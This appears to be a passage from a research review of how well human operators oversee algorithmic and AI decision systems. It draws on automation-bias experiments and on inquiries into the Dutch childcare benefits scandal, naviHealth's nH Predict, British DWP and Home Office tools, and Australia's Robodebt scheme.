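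Explanations can help people catch errors if they make checking easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to solve mazes with a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. An explanation that was as hard to check as the maze itself did not help. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) cites a Stanford analysis that reached the same conclusion, and adds that people need a reason to check.

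A risk score only partly meets the first condition. A caseworker who learns that earlier reports raised the score can look them up and check whether the data are right, which would have exposed the zeros in Allegheny. She cannot verify the forecast itself the way one can trace a path through a maze, because the outcome lies up to two years ahead.

### A warning that a system discriminates

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested what professionals do when they know that a system takes account of gender and nationality. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They report the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) and in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

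The applicants were real people, 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and then played a lending game. In the game, each received 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

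A control group of 460 decided without AI. Another 477 used a "generic" system that considered all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The remaining 474 used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and users of the fair system that relying on it ensured they would not.

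Users followed the two systems equally, but only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, users chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared among users of the fair system, and users of the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

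The professionals passed on the system's bias even though they disagreed with its recommendation nearly half the time. An auditor who saw that override rate might conclude that they were checking the recommendation vigorously. The rate was misleading because people can reject many individual recommendations and still shift their decisions as a whole in the direction of the system's bias, which is a different reason from those in the agency records.

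Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred male or German applicants chose them more often. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to suit these preferences. However, the preferences had about as much influence in the group with no AI. The simplest reading is that people favoured the applicants they liked whatever the screen showed, so a fairer algorithm could not make the decisions fair by itself.

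The recommendations also did little for the quality of the choices.

| Average result | Generic system | Fair system | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: units repaid by the applicants people chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Banking: units repaid by the applicants the system recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants people chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants the system recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

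Professionals without AI did no better than if they had picked at random, and those with AI did no better than those without. This is worse than the average result in the meta-analysis, where AI help improved on people alone. The systems were probably not as good as the table suggests, because Gaudeul and colleagues trained them on the same applicants the professionals later judged and did not test them on a separate group.

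Every user of a system also saw an explanation, which marked each characteristic with a plus or minus sign. In later interviews, some participants said that the AI judged characteristics one at a time, while they themselves could see how the characteristics fitted together. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the system did combine characteristics in complicated ways, but the simplified explanation made it look as if it were adding up points. The explanation thus gave people a mistaken reason to trust themselves over the system.

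The experiment provides limited evidence about the warning's effect because everyone who used the generic system received it. They might have followed the system more closely without it. The researchers also did not tell participants what an employer wanted. Participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well, and following the generic system would have paid them more than following the fair one. A banker who followed a discriminatory recommendation despite the warning was therefore doing what the experiment rewarded, even if she did not know how much it paid.

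### Loyalty to the company

The widely quoted finding that professionals put their company first comes from interviews with 13 volunteers after the experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, states the finding as "Professionals often prioritised company interests over fairness". The volunteers thought aloud while choosing applicants and then learned how the system had reached its recommendations.

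Some interviewees accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. A German finance professional asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said the answer depended on company policy. The interviewees generally saw their job as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. With so few volunteers and no comparison group, it is unclear how common this loyalty is among the 1,411 participants, or whether it affected their choices.

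Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially discrimination by AI systems. Yet 71% of participants in the main experiment said their company had a diversity policy, and 77% of those thought the company implemented it well or very well. An employee can evidently know that her company has a policy without knowing whether it requires her to reject a particular recommendation, and the interviewees asked for guidance on this.

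If such employees do put the company first, an employer that wanted fairer decisions would have an easier task than one whose staff resisted its aims. It could tell them that it valued equal treatment and how much performance it would sacrifice to achieve this. In the experiment, following the fair system instead of the generic one would have cost about 5 units on a loan of 100, and a bank could say whether it accepted that loss. But its staff might not believe it if it still paid them according to repayments alone.

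People may also accept advice because it suits a prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a hypothetical decision about staff with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the experiments. In an experiment with 904 citizens, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants.

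Other writers sometimes cite the work as evidence of selective acceptance among civil servants, but the civil servants did the opposite. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that timing may explain the civil servants' behaviour, because the survey took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped tax officials discriminate against parents claiming childcare benefits. If the scandal made officials more careful about discrimination, this would be some of the best evidence that a strong message about what matters can change decisions. But the researchers had no comparison group of civil servants who had not heard the news, and civil servants also differ from other citizens in training and experience.

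### Having to answer for a decision

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias in the cockpit. Airline pilots flew simulated flights in which automated systems gave wrong information or failed to report a problem. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

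Students responded more to the same kind of pressure. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simplified flight task and held some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of omission and commission than the others. Students held accountable for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not show the same benefit.

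An office that demands accurate decisions but monitors only how many cases its staff close is, in effect, treating them like the participants in Skitka's experiment who were not held accountable for accuracy. The results for pilots also suggest that professionals who already expect to answer for their work may not change much when reminded of it.

Neither experiment reproduces the accountability operators usually face. The pilots and students had to account for how well they did, whether or not they had followed the automation. Allegheny's supervisors and the recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had to justify their decisions only when they departed from the system's recommendation, which favours the recommendation even when it is wrong. Having to justify agreement as well might make operators examine every recommendation more carefully. An agency could easily compare the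 two rules by asking half of its staff to write one sentence about every decision and the other half to write only about overrides. Because the extra writing would take time, the agency would need to give both groups about the same amount to write.

Money can also make people check more. In the maze experiments, participants who could earn a larger bonus for correct answers accepted fewer wrong answers. The bonus worked because the researchers could mark each answer as right or wrong. A child protection agency cannot mark a dismissal in this way. If it paid staff for agreeing with later court decisions, it would encourage them to predict what judges will decide.

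### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Missing a software error is similar to an operator accepting a wrong recommendation, with the advantage that researchers know where the error is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could program in Python. A coding agent wrote a small program to a written specification, and the participant had to check it and hand it over.

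Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that automatic checks reported, and one with a silent fault that the checks missed. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the start that passing the checks did not guarantee that the program met every requirement. Participants could reopen the specification, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

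Participants left the silent fault in place in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had found and fixed the fault, so an employer who asked staff how sure they were would learn almost nothing about which programs to check again.

The participants had much of the information that operators elsewhere lack. They had a specification of what the program had to do, no manager penalised them for disagreeing with the agent, and they decided for themselves when a program was finished. They also knew that the checks were incomplete. Some lacked skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no difference.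 More information about the purpose of the work would not obviously have helped any of them.

How thoroughly people checked made more difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of the gap must be the time spent repairing the fault after finding it. Participants also spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they succeeded, compared with 43% where they failed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they were reading and thinking. An employer who tracked keystrokes to check that staff were paying attention could end up rewarding those who were less likely to deal with faults.

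Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught a fault, but only when each person's ratings were compared with each other. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the fault. Comparisons between people meant little because some rated themselves highly on everything.

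### What happens after a mistake comes to light

Participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round. They then saw the results of their three programs and fixed 51% in the next round. Few experiments have tested the effect of learning what became of one's earlier decisions, which hotline screeners almost never find out. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because all participants saw their results and had also had more practice by then. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so if the feedback did help, it improved participants' checking without making them noticeably less confident.

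An obvious failure had a shorter effect, if any. Overall, participants caught silent faults about equally often before and after a task in which the checks had failed. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a significant difference after adjusting for difficulty, but it would need to be replicated in a larger group.

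If alertness fades after one good result, the errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose to plant among an agent's actions would have to be frequent. An occasional planted error would measure users' attention but do little to maintain it. In an earlier set of 12 interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, two users described the same pattern. One said that an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Another had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

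In an opinion article describing his own experiments, Spatola reports that people who received direct answers from a system came to rely on it more than people whom it helped to think through the problem. He also reports that when the system later gave wrong answers, the habit of relying on it made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. He gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

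Workload has had less attention than exposure in these experiments. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", and Spatola argues that productivity targets make it reasonable for staff to accept output without checking it. Neither the coding experiment nor the Joint Research Centre's varied the number of cases per participant or the time for each case, so neither can show how much less useful good information becomes when an operator has 12 minutes per family.

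### Eight tutors over three months

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, but operators do the same work for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) built on the exam-marking workshop by following eight university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant as part of their job. The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymous conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

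The tutors did not know what they were aiming for. In a workshop after six weeks, one said that commenting felt like giving an opinion. After 12 weeks, another said that tutors "really don't know what exactly is the goal" for the assistant's behaviour. By then the first tutor had noticed that what seemed a problem in one conversation seemed the opposite in another. Practice did not solve this, and only one tutor reported feeling more competent at the task in week 9 than in week 5, while some felt less competent.

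They also could not see whether their comments changed anything, and for two months the comments changed nothing. The lecturer first wanted to know how good they were before letting them affect students. In week 9, Faas and colleagues used recurring comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, telling it to explain less of the context and give less away in its hints. At the same time they added five features to the tutors' screen:

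- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way of saving a conversation for later
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way of sending messages to students.

All but one of the tutors then felt more competent, and the other felt no change. They liked the filter because it let them choose interesting conversations, and some used saved conversations to ask colleagues or teaching assistants what the right answer was. They were still unsure about their impact. One had noticed a change in the assistant's behaviour but did not see later comments lead to steady improvement. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for an organisation that does not act on what its overseers report.

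The study had no control group, so it cannot establish which change helped, or whether the tutors would have felt more competent by week 12 anyway. The researchers also did not measure whether the tutors noticed more of the assistant's mistakes. This matters most for the filter, because a tutor who picks the liveliest conversations may miss mistakes in the dull ones. Still, the study is unusual in showing how an unclear goal affected people over months. The tutors' own solution was to talk to each other, and they had been sharing conversations privately before the researchers gave them a page for it.

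### Knowledge that nobody has tested

Experimenters have concentrated on two of the six information needs. They have often varied what people know about the system, mostly by explaining its predictions, and the randomised trial in Colorado varied what teams knew about the case by giving only some of them a risk score. The coding experiment touched on past outcomes, but without a comparison group. None of the experiments described here varied whether operators received a clear statement of the organisation's priorities or of when they were free to override the system, or whether they could see the overall pattern of decisions.

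A fairly simple experiment could test whether telling screeners an agency's priorities changes their decisions. Suppose a hotline would accept up to five needless investigations to avoid missing one dangerous case, so it wants an investigation whenever the probability of harm is above one in six. It could tell half of its screeners this and give the other half the usual instructions to use their judgement. Both groups would then decide the same past reports, some from types where about 10% of children had come to harm and some from types where about 25% had. If not knowing the priorities was the problem, the informed screeners should dismiss more of the low-risk reports and investigate more of the high-risk ones than the others do. If both groups decided alike, the agency would have to look at the screeners' workload, their fear of blame, or their own views about which mistake is worse.

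Half of each group could work under a strict time limit, which would also show whether being busy cancels the benefit of knowing the aims. The main difficulty would be finding an organisation willing to put a number on the trade-off, because newspapers would probably report a figure such as five to one.

The effect of showing people the overall pattern of decisions is harder to test. A supervisor who has seen that her office dismisses far more reports from one district than from another cannot forget it when the next report comes in, so researchers would have to assign whole offices to see the figures or not. They would need many offices, and months of decisions from each, to distinguish a change in the pattern from ordinary variation. The experiment would be worth the effort because people may be unable to detect such a pattern from their own decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's data,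 Gaudeul and colleagues could detect that the generic system had tilted choices towards men only by combining thousands of decisions. Each professional made 12, and one who chose seven men and five women could not tell whether the system had influenced her.

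## Inquiries, audits and lawsuits

In experiments, researchers decide what participants know, but investigators with legal powers can obtain a real organisation's instructions, targets and emails and compare them with what it told the public. Four cases allow this comparison: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an American insurer's forecasts of how long patients need care, fraud and immigration tools in Britain, and Australia's Robodebt scheme. Findings by a regulator or royal commission carry more weight than the allegations that begin a lawsuit, because they are made after hearing the organisation's side. A court that lets a lawsuit proceed has not decided whether the allegations are true.

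### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out afterwards what each family was entitled to, so a family can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a risk classification model to pick out applications likely to contain mistakes, which staff then reviewed by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) states that nobody told the reviewers why the model had given an application a high score.

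In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), investigators concluded that reviewers could not see which indicators a score was based on. They also quoted a written statement in which the tax authorities admitted that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it.

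The model compared each application with earlier correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. A reviewer who knew only that the score was high had to look for something wrong, while one who knew that distance had raised it could have asked the mother and learned, for example, that the nursery was next to her office.

Not having Dutch nationality also raised the score. Reviewers could see an applicant's nationality in the file, but not that the model had already used it. A reviewer who found a foreign nationality suspicious would therefore have counted it twice without realising. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

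The tax authorities' account of their own conduct was unreliable. In July 2017 they told the regulator that they held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. In January 2020 the system still held the second nationality of 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

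The director also said the model was meant to catch mistakes early and so spare parents large repayments at the end of the year. But according to Amnesty International, the tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters. Officials trying to protect parents from large debts would not have needed such a target.

The repayment rules were harsh regardless of what a reviewer knew. Suppose a mother received €12,000 in a year and paid €100 of her share of the costs late. The authorities could reclaim the whole €12,000 because of a single late or incomplete payment. If they had labelled her a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and she could no longer repay in instalments. They used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of instalment requests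 faster. A reviewer who knew exactly why the model had chosen her file could have seen that her mistake was trivial, but the rules would still have allowed the authorities to reclaim the full amount.

The model probably selected only a minority of the victims. Staff told the regulator that reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, or about 1,200 a year, while the scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. The tax authorities said instead that reviewers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, so the number may have been higher. Officials also selected people by nationality without using the model, and explaining its scores to reviewers would not have helped those families. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, for example, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it.

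Missing information harmed parents more directly than reviewers. When parents asked which document was missing or which entry was wrong, the authorities often did not answer. Some families lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. The authorities may sometimes have failed to answer because reviewers did not know the reason themselves, but Amnesty International describes a consistent refusal to explain decisions, which goes well beyond gaps in what reviewers knew.

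The cabinet took political responsibility by resigning in January 2021. Legal responsibility under data protection law fell on the finance minister. According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, the regulator later imposed a fine formally addressed to the minister, who could still object to it. The state secretary responsible for benefits told parliament in December 2021 that she had endorsed the regulator's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Compensation was still unfinished in 2025.

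### An insurer's forecast of recovery

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65, and must cover the same basic care. Many patients leave hospital still needing nursing or rehabilitation, known as post-acute care. The company naviHealth manages this care for insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how many days of this care a patient will need. Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, moved its Medicare Advantage patients to naviHealth the following year.

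UnitedHealth has described the nH Predict algorithm as a guide that helps staff, families and care providers plan, and denies that it decides coverage. In November 2023 the medical news outlet STAT reported that managers had expected staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict forecast, and later within 1%. Patients' families sued the same month, alleging that the company used the algorithm to override doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from its forecasts.

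The reported target, if accurate, would have left almost no room for judgement. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reproduces a forecast of 16.6 days for one patient. Three per cent of that is half a day, and one per cent is four hours. Managers may have measured the average over many patients, and then an employee could have allowed one patient a longer stay by cutting another's short. Either way, knowing more about a patient's recovery would not have helped the employee unless the patient happened to recover on schedule.

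The subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, but they cite STAT, not those documents, for the performance goals. The patient with the 16.6-day forecast received a denial on her 17th day, according to her lawyer. That timing is consistent with staff obeying the forecast, but also with the forecast being right. The denial came in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

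The refusal figures are much more reliable because the companies supplied them. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over the same period. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who looked only at that published rate would have missed the increase in post-acute refusals.

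But these refusals mostly concern admission, while the alleged target was for length of stay. The company told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, but a January 2022 presentation describes a care coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made such decisions. The rise in refusals is therefore good evidence that something in the company changed, but it does little to show that staff had to follow the forecast.

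Meeting minutes from 2021 are a rare record of managers discussing what their reviewers should rely on. One tool pointed doctors and nurses to relevant passages in a patient's records and saved six to ten minutes per request. When committee members asked whether it might bias the reviewers, they were told that the reviewer was responsible for checking the evidence. Another model had increased refusals in testing. According to the minutes, this was because the original review had missed evidence against the request. If so, the reviewers had become better informed. To find out, the company could have checked whether the model also turned up overlooked evidence in the patient's favour.

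In April 2022 naviHealth also instructed employees who took calls from hospitals and nursing homes requesting care not to guide callers or give them answers to its questions. Its stated purpose was to get the right patients to the right level of care. An insurer has reason to stop callers from saying whatever secures approval, but a hospital that does not know which facts matter may leave out the ones that would have justified the stay.

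Humana, by contrast, told its own reviewers plainly what it was concerned about. In training sessions in late 2021, it stressed that long-term acute care hospitals were a "high-cost intervention" and taught strategies for explaining refusals. Its refusal rate for these hospitals was 54% higher in 2022 than in 2020. Part of the rise is explained by Humana's relaxation of some requirements during the pandemic, so the training may have had a smaller effect than the figure suggests. Still, this is the nearest thing in the American documents to a test of telling operators what the organisation wants. If the training worked, clearer communication produced more refusals. Whether that brought decisions closer to Humana's stated intent depends on whether one believes that the intent was medical necessity.

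Some of Humana's reviewers objected when the company suggested hospice care as an alternative to these hospitals. Medical directors removed the suggestion from the letters to patients' doctors, but it stayed in some training material. Staff can evidently change, at least in part, a practice they think is improper.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer had promised members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge reasoned that a court could decide whether the company had kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's own coverage rules. The judge did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced anybody's judgement. The Senate report held no one liable, but recommended that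 the federal agency in charge of Medicare collect refusal rates for each kind of care, audit insurers whose rates jump, and stop predictive tools from having undue influence on reviewers.

### Fraud and immigration tools in Britain

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives. They later repay it. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let people apply for advances online, auditors counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. In 2021 the department introduced a machine-learning model that sends the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or rejects them. A spokesperson said that "Real people always make the final call", as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

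The department's permanent secretary told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which saved less than £5 million, or at most about £710 per rejection. These figures do not include the number of flagged requests that staff approved, so they do not show how often staff disagreed with the model. Fraud in advances fell by far more than these savings over the same years, mostly because of other controls. The model profiled around one million people in a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

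The department's own fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found that the model flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, but that staff rejected the same proportion of flagged requests from both groups. How reassuring the equal rejection rates are depends on how independently staff decide. Suppose the model flags 100 of 10,000 British applicants and 200 of 10,000 foreign ones, and staff reject half of the flagged requests in each group. The same rejection rate could result from staff investigating properly and catching twice as much fraud among the foreign applicants, or from staff rejecting half of whatever the model flags without looking closely, in which case they may have wrongly refused twice as many foreign applicants.

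The results for age are more informative. The model flagged people aged 35 and over more often than younger people, but staff rejected a smaller share of the older group's requests. Reviewers who rejected flagged requests indiscriminately would not have produced this difference, so they probably exercised some judgement. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. It could test its reviewers' independence by mixing in some requests that the model had not flagged, without telling the reviewers which were which. This is one of the few situations in which withholding information from operators could help an organisation learn more.

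Outsiders still cannot tell what the reviewers see. The department says they look at all available and relevant information. Its transparency record omits details in 17 fields, including how it collects, processes and shares data, on the grounds that fraudsters could exploit them. Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports similar complaints from Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch in July 2025. Fraudsters could use a list of risk factors, but it is hard to see how they would benefit from knowing whether reviewers receive reasons or how much time reviewers have.

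Reviewers may not have enough time to check cases properly. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) found that departments had not always provided enough staff to review flagged payments. The auditors were concerned about savings the government was missing, but having too few reviewers could also lead to hasty decisions about people who need money for food and rent. Nobody has established that this happened with advances. In April 2026 the model was still in use, and the department planned to publish an assessment of its effectiveness during the year.

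The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends action on people facing removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials reportedly have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation and tick boxes giving the reasons, whereas to accept one they click a button and confirm that the records are up to date. The Home Office says that the tool is a set of rules, not AI, and that a person remains responsible for every decision.

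Both accounts can be true. The official is free to disagree, but disagreeing takes longer, and this extra time corresponds to the fixed cost of an override in the formal models. In a hypothetical example, if each explanation took five minutes and an official handled 40 cases a day, rejecting a quarter of the recommendations would add 50 minutes to her day. How much this matters depends on her caseload and how often the tool is wrong, and the form's design shows neither. If the Home Office asked for a brief reason whether officials accepted or rejected a recommendation, it would also learn why they agree, which a click doesn't show.

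### Warnings about Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, using a method that its own staff could see was wrong. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.

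A simplified example shows the mistake. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system treats this average as her earnings in each fortnight on benefit. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$400 in each of those 13 fortnights. The government therefore asks her to repay A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

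Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated income mismatches themselves and could ask employers for wage records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government sped up the process by removing most of the checks that had prevented averaged income from producing false debts, though it still employed many of the officers who knew how to do them.

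The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard from some of the staff who worked on the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017, explaining in detail how the process was producing wrong debts. Others raised the problem with their managers. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

Taylor's warning added detail about how the errors arose, but senior officials already had reason to doubt the whole scheme. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlikely to be lawful without new legislation. The Commission found that the minister responsible at the time, Scott Morrison, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled about this, a finding he rejects. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, and the government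 neither appealed nor changed its practice. Senior officials also had a reason not to listen to warnings, because the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025. Individual officials were held to account for the scheme to a greater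 extent than in the Netherlands, and those found at fault were senior officials rather than the staff who had sent the letters.

### Would better-informed staff have prevented the harm?

| Case | What staff were missing | Rule, target or incentive | Evidence for the rule, target or incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Why the model had chosen a file | Recover enough money to cover costs; presume intent above €3,000 | Parliamentary inquiry, as Amnesty International reports it |
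| UnitedHealth's naviHealth | Not established | Keep stays within 1% to 3% of the forecast | Press reports and allegations in a lawsuit |
| DWP advances | Not public | Not public | None |
| Home Office immigration tool | Not established | Written reasons only for a rejection | Freedom of information documents |
| Robodebt | Little; they understood the error | Savings already in the budget | Royal Commission |

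Of the operators discussed here, only the Dutch reviewers certainly lacked information they needed. If they had known why families had been flagged, they could have asked parents sensible questions and cleared innocent families sooner. The use of nationality might also have been exposed years earlier, because dozens of people would have seen it on their screens. Telling the reviewers more would have prevented some of the accusations but done little to make the consequences less severe, because they had no power over the repayment rules, which turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

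If the allegations about naviHealth are true, more information would have made no difference to most of the staff concerned. A coordinator who could see that a patient still needed help to walk would have had all the relevant information, but she would still have missed her target if she kept him in the nursing home. The lawsuit has to settle whether this happened. The useful documents would be performance reviews and dismissal letters, because an employer can call a forecast a guide and still penalise everyone who departs from it.

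Robodebt's operators had the right information but no authority to act on it. Giving them that authority would have meant restoring the check with employers, and the savings depended on skipping that check. Taylor's message reached the top of the department, so a channel for reporting problems existed, but nobody senior stood to lose anything by ignoring the message.

In two of the cases, the organisation's public account was misleading. The Dutch tax authorities denied selecting people by nationality, although their model did so. In Australia, officials and ministers defended as lawful a method that the government's own lawyers had questioned. An operator who followed the stated intent, by treating all nationalities alike or by claiming only debts that people really owed, would have been working against her employer. Anyone measuring how far such operators depart from the intent must first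 decide whether to use the published intent or the actual one.

The British evidence differs because no inquiry has found that either tool caused large-scale harm. The documents support the narrower criticism that both departments cite a human decision-maker as the safeguard, but neither has published the information needed to judge whether it works, such as how often staff disagree with the tool, how long they spend on a case, and how often they are right.

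### Which failures reach an inquiry

Inquiries start from disasters, so their findings make the problems they uncover seem to lead to disaster more often than they do. Suppose staff send warnings about 60 out of 100 systems, and ten systems later fail badly, including nine that staff had warned about. The risk of failure is then 15% with a warning and 2.5% without, so warnings are worth heeding, but 51 of the 60 systems with warnings did not fail badly. An inquiry into the ten failures would find ignored warnings in nine of them, and readers might wrongly conclude that a system with unhappy staff is almost sure to fail.

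Systems that wrongly take something away from many people at once are also more likely to reach a court than systems that withhold help without people noticing. A person who receives a letter demanding a false debt can show it to a journalist or a lawyer. A person who receives benefits by mistake seldom complains, and a jobseeker who was never offered a course may not know that anyone made a decision about her. Courts and parliaments can also only study organisations that wrote things down. An instruction that a manager gives aloud leaves no record, and the child welfare workers in Wisconsin who taught each other to adjust their assessment scores probably did not do so by email.

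Systems seen as successful get much less scrutiny than those that fail. Revenue NSW, whose caseworkers call vulnerable people before collecting their debts, appears in the research because a government held it up as a model. Nobody has gone through its internal emails, which might also contain ignored warnings.

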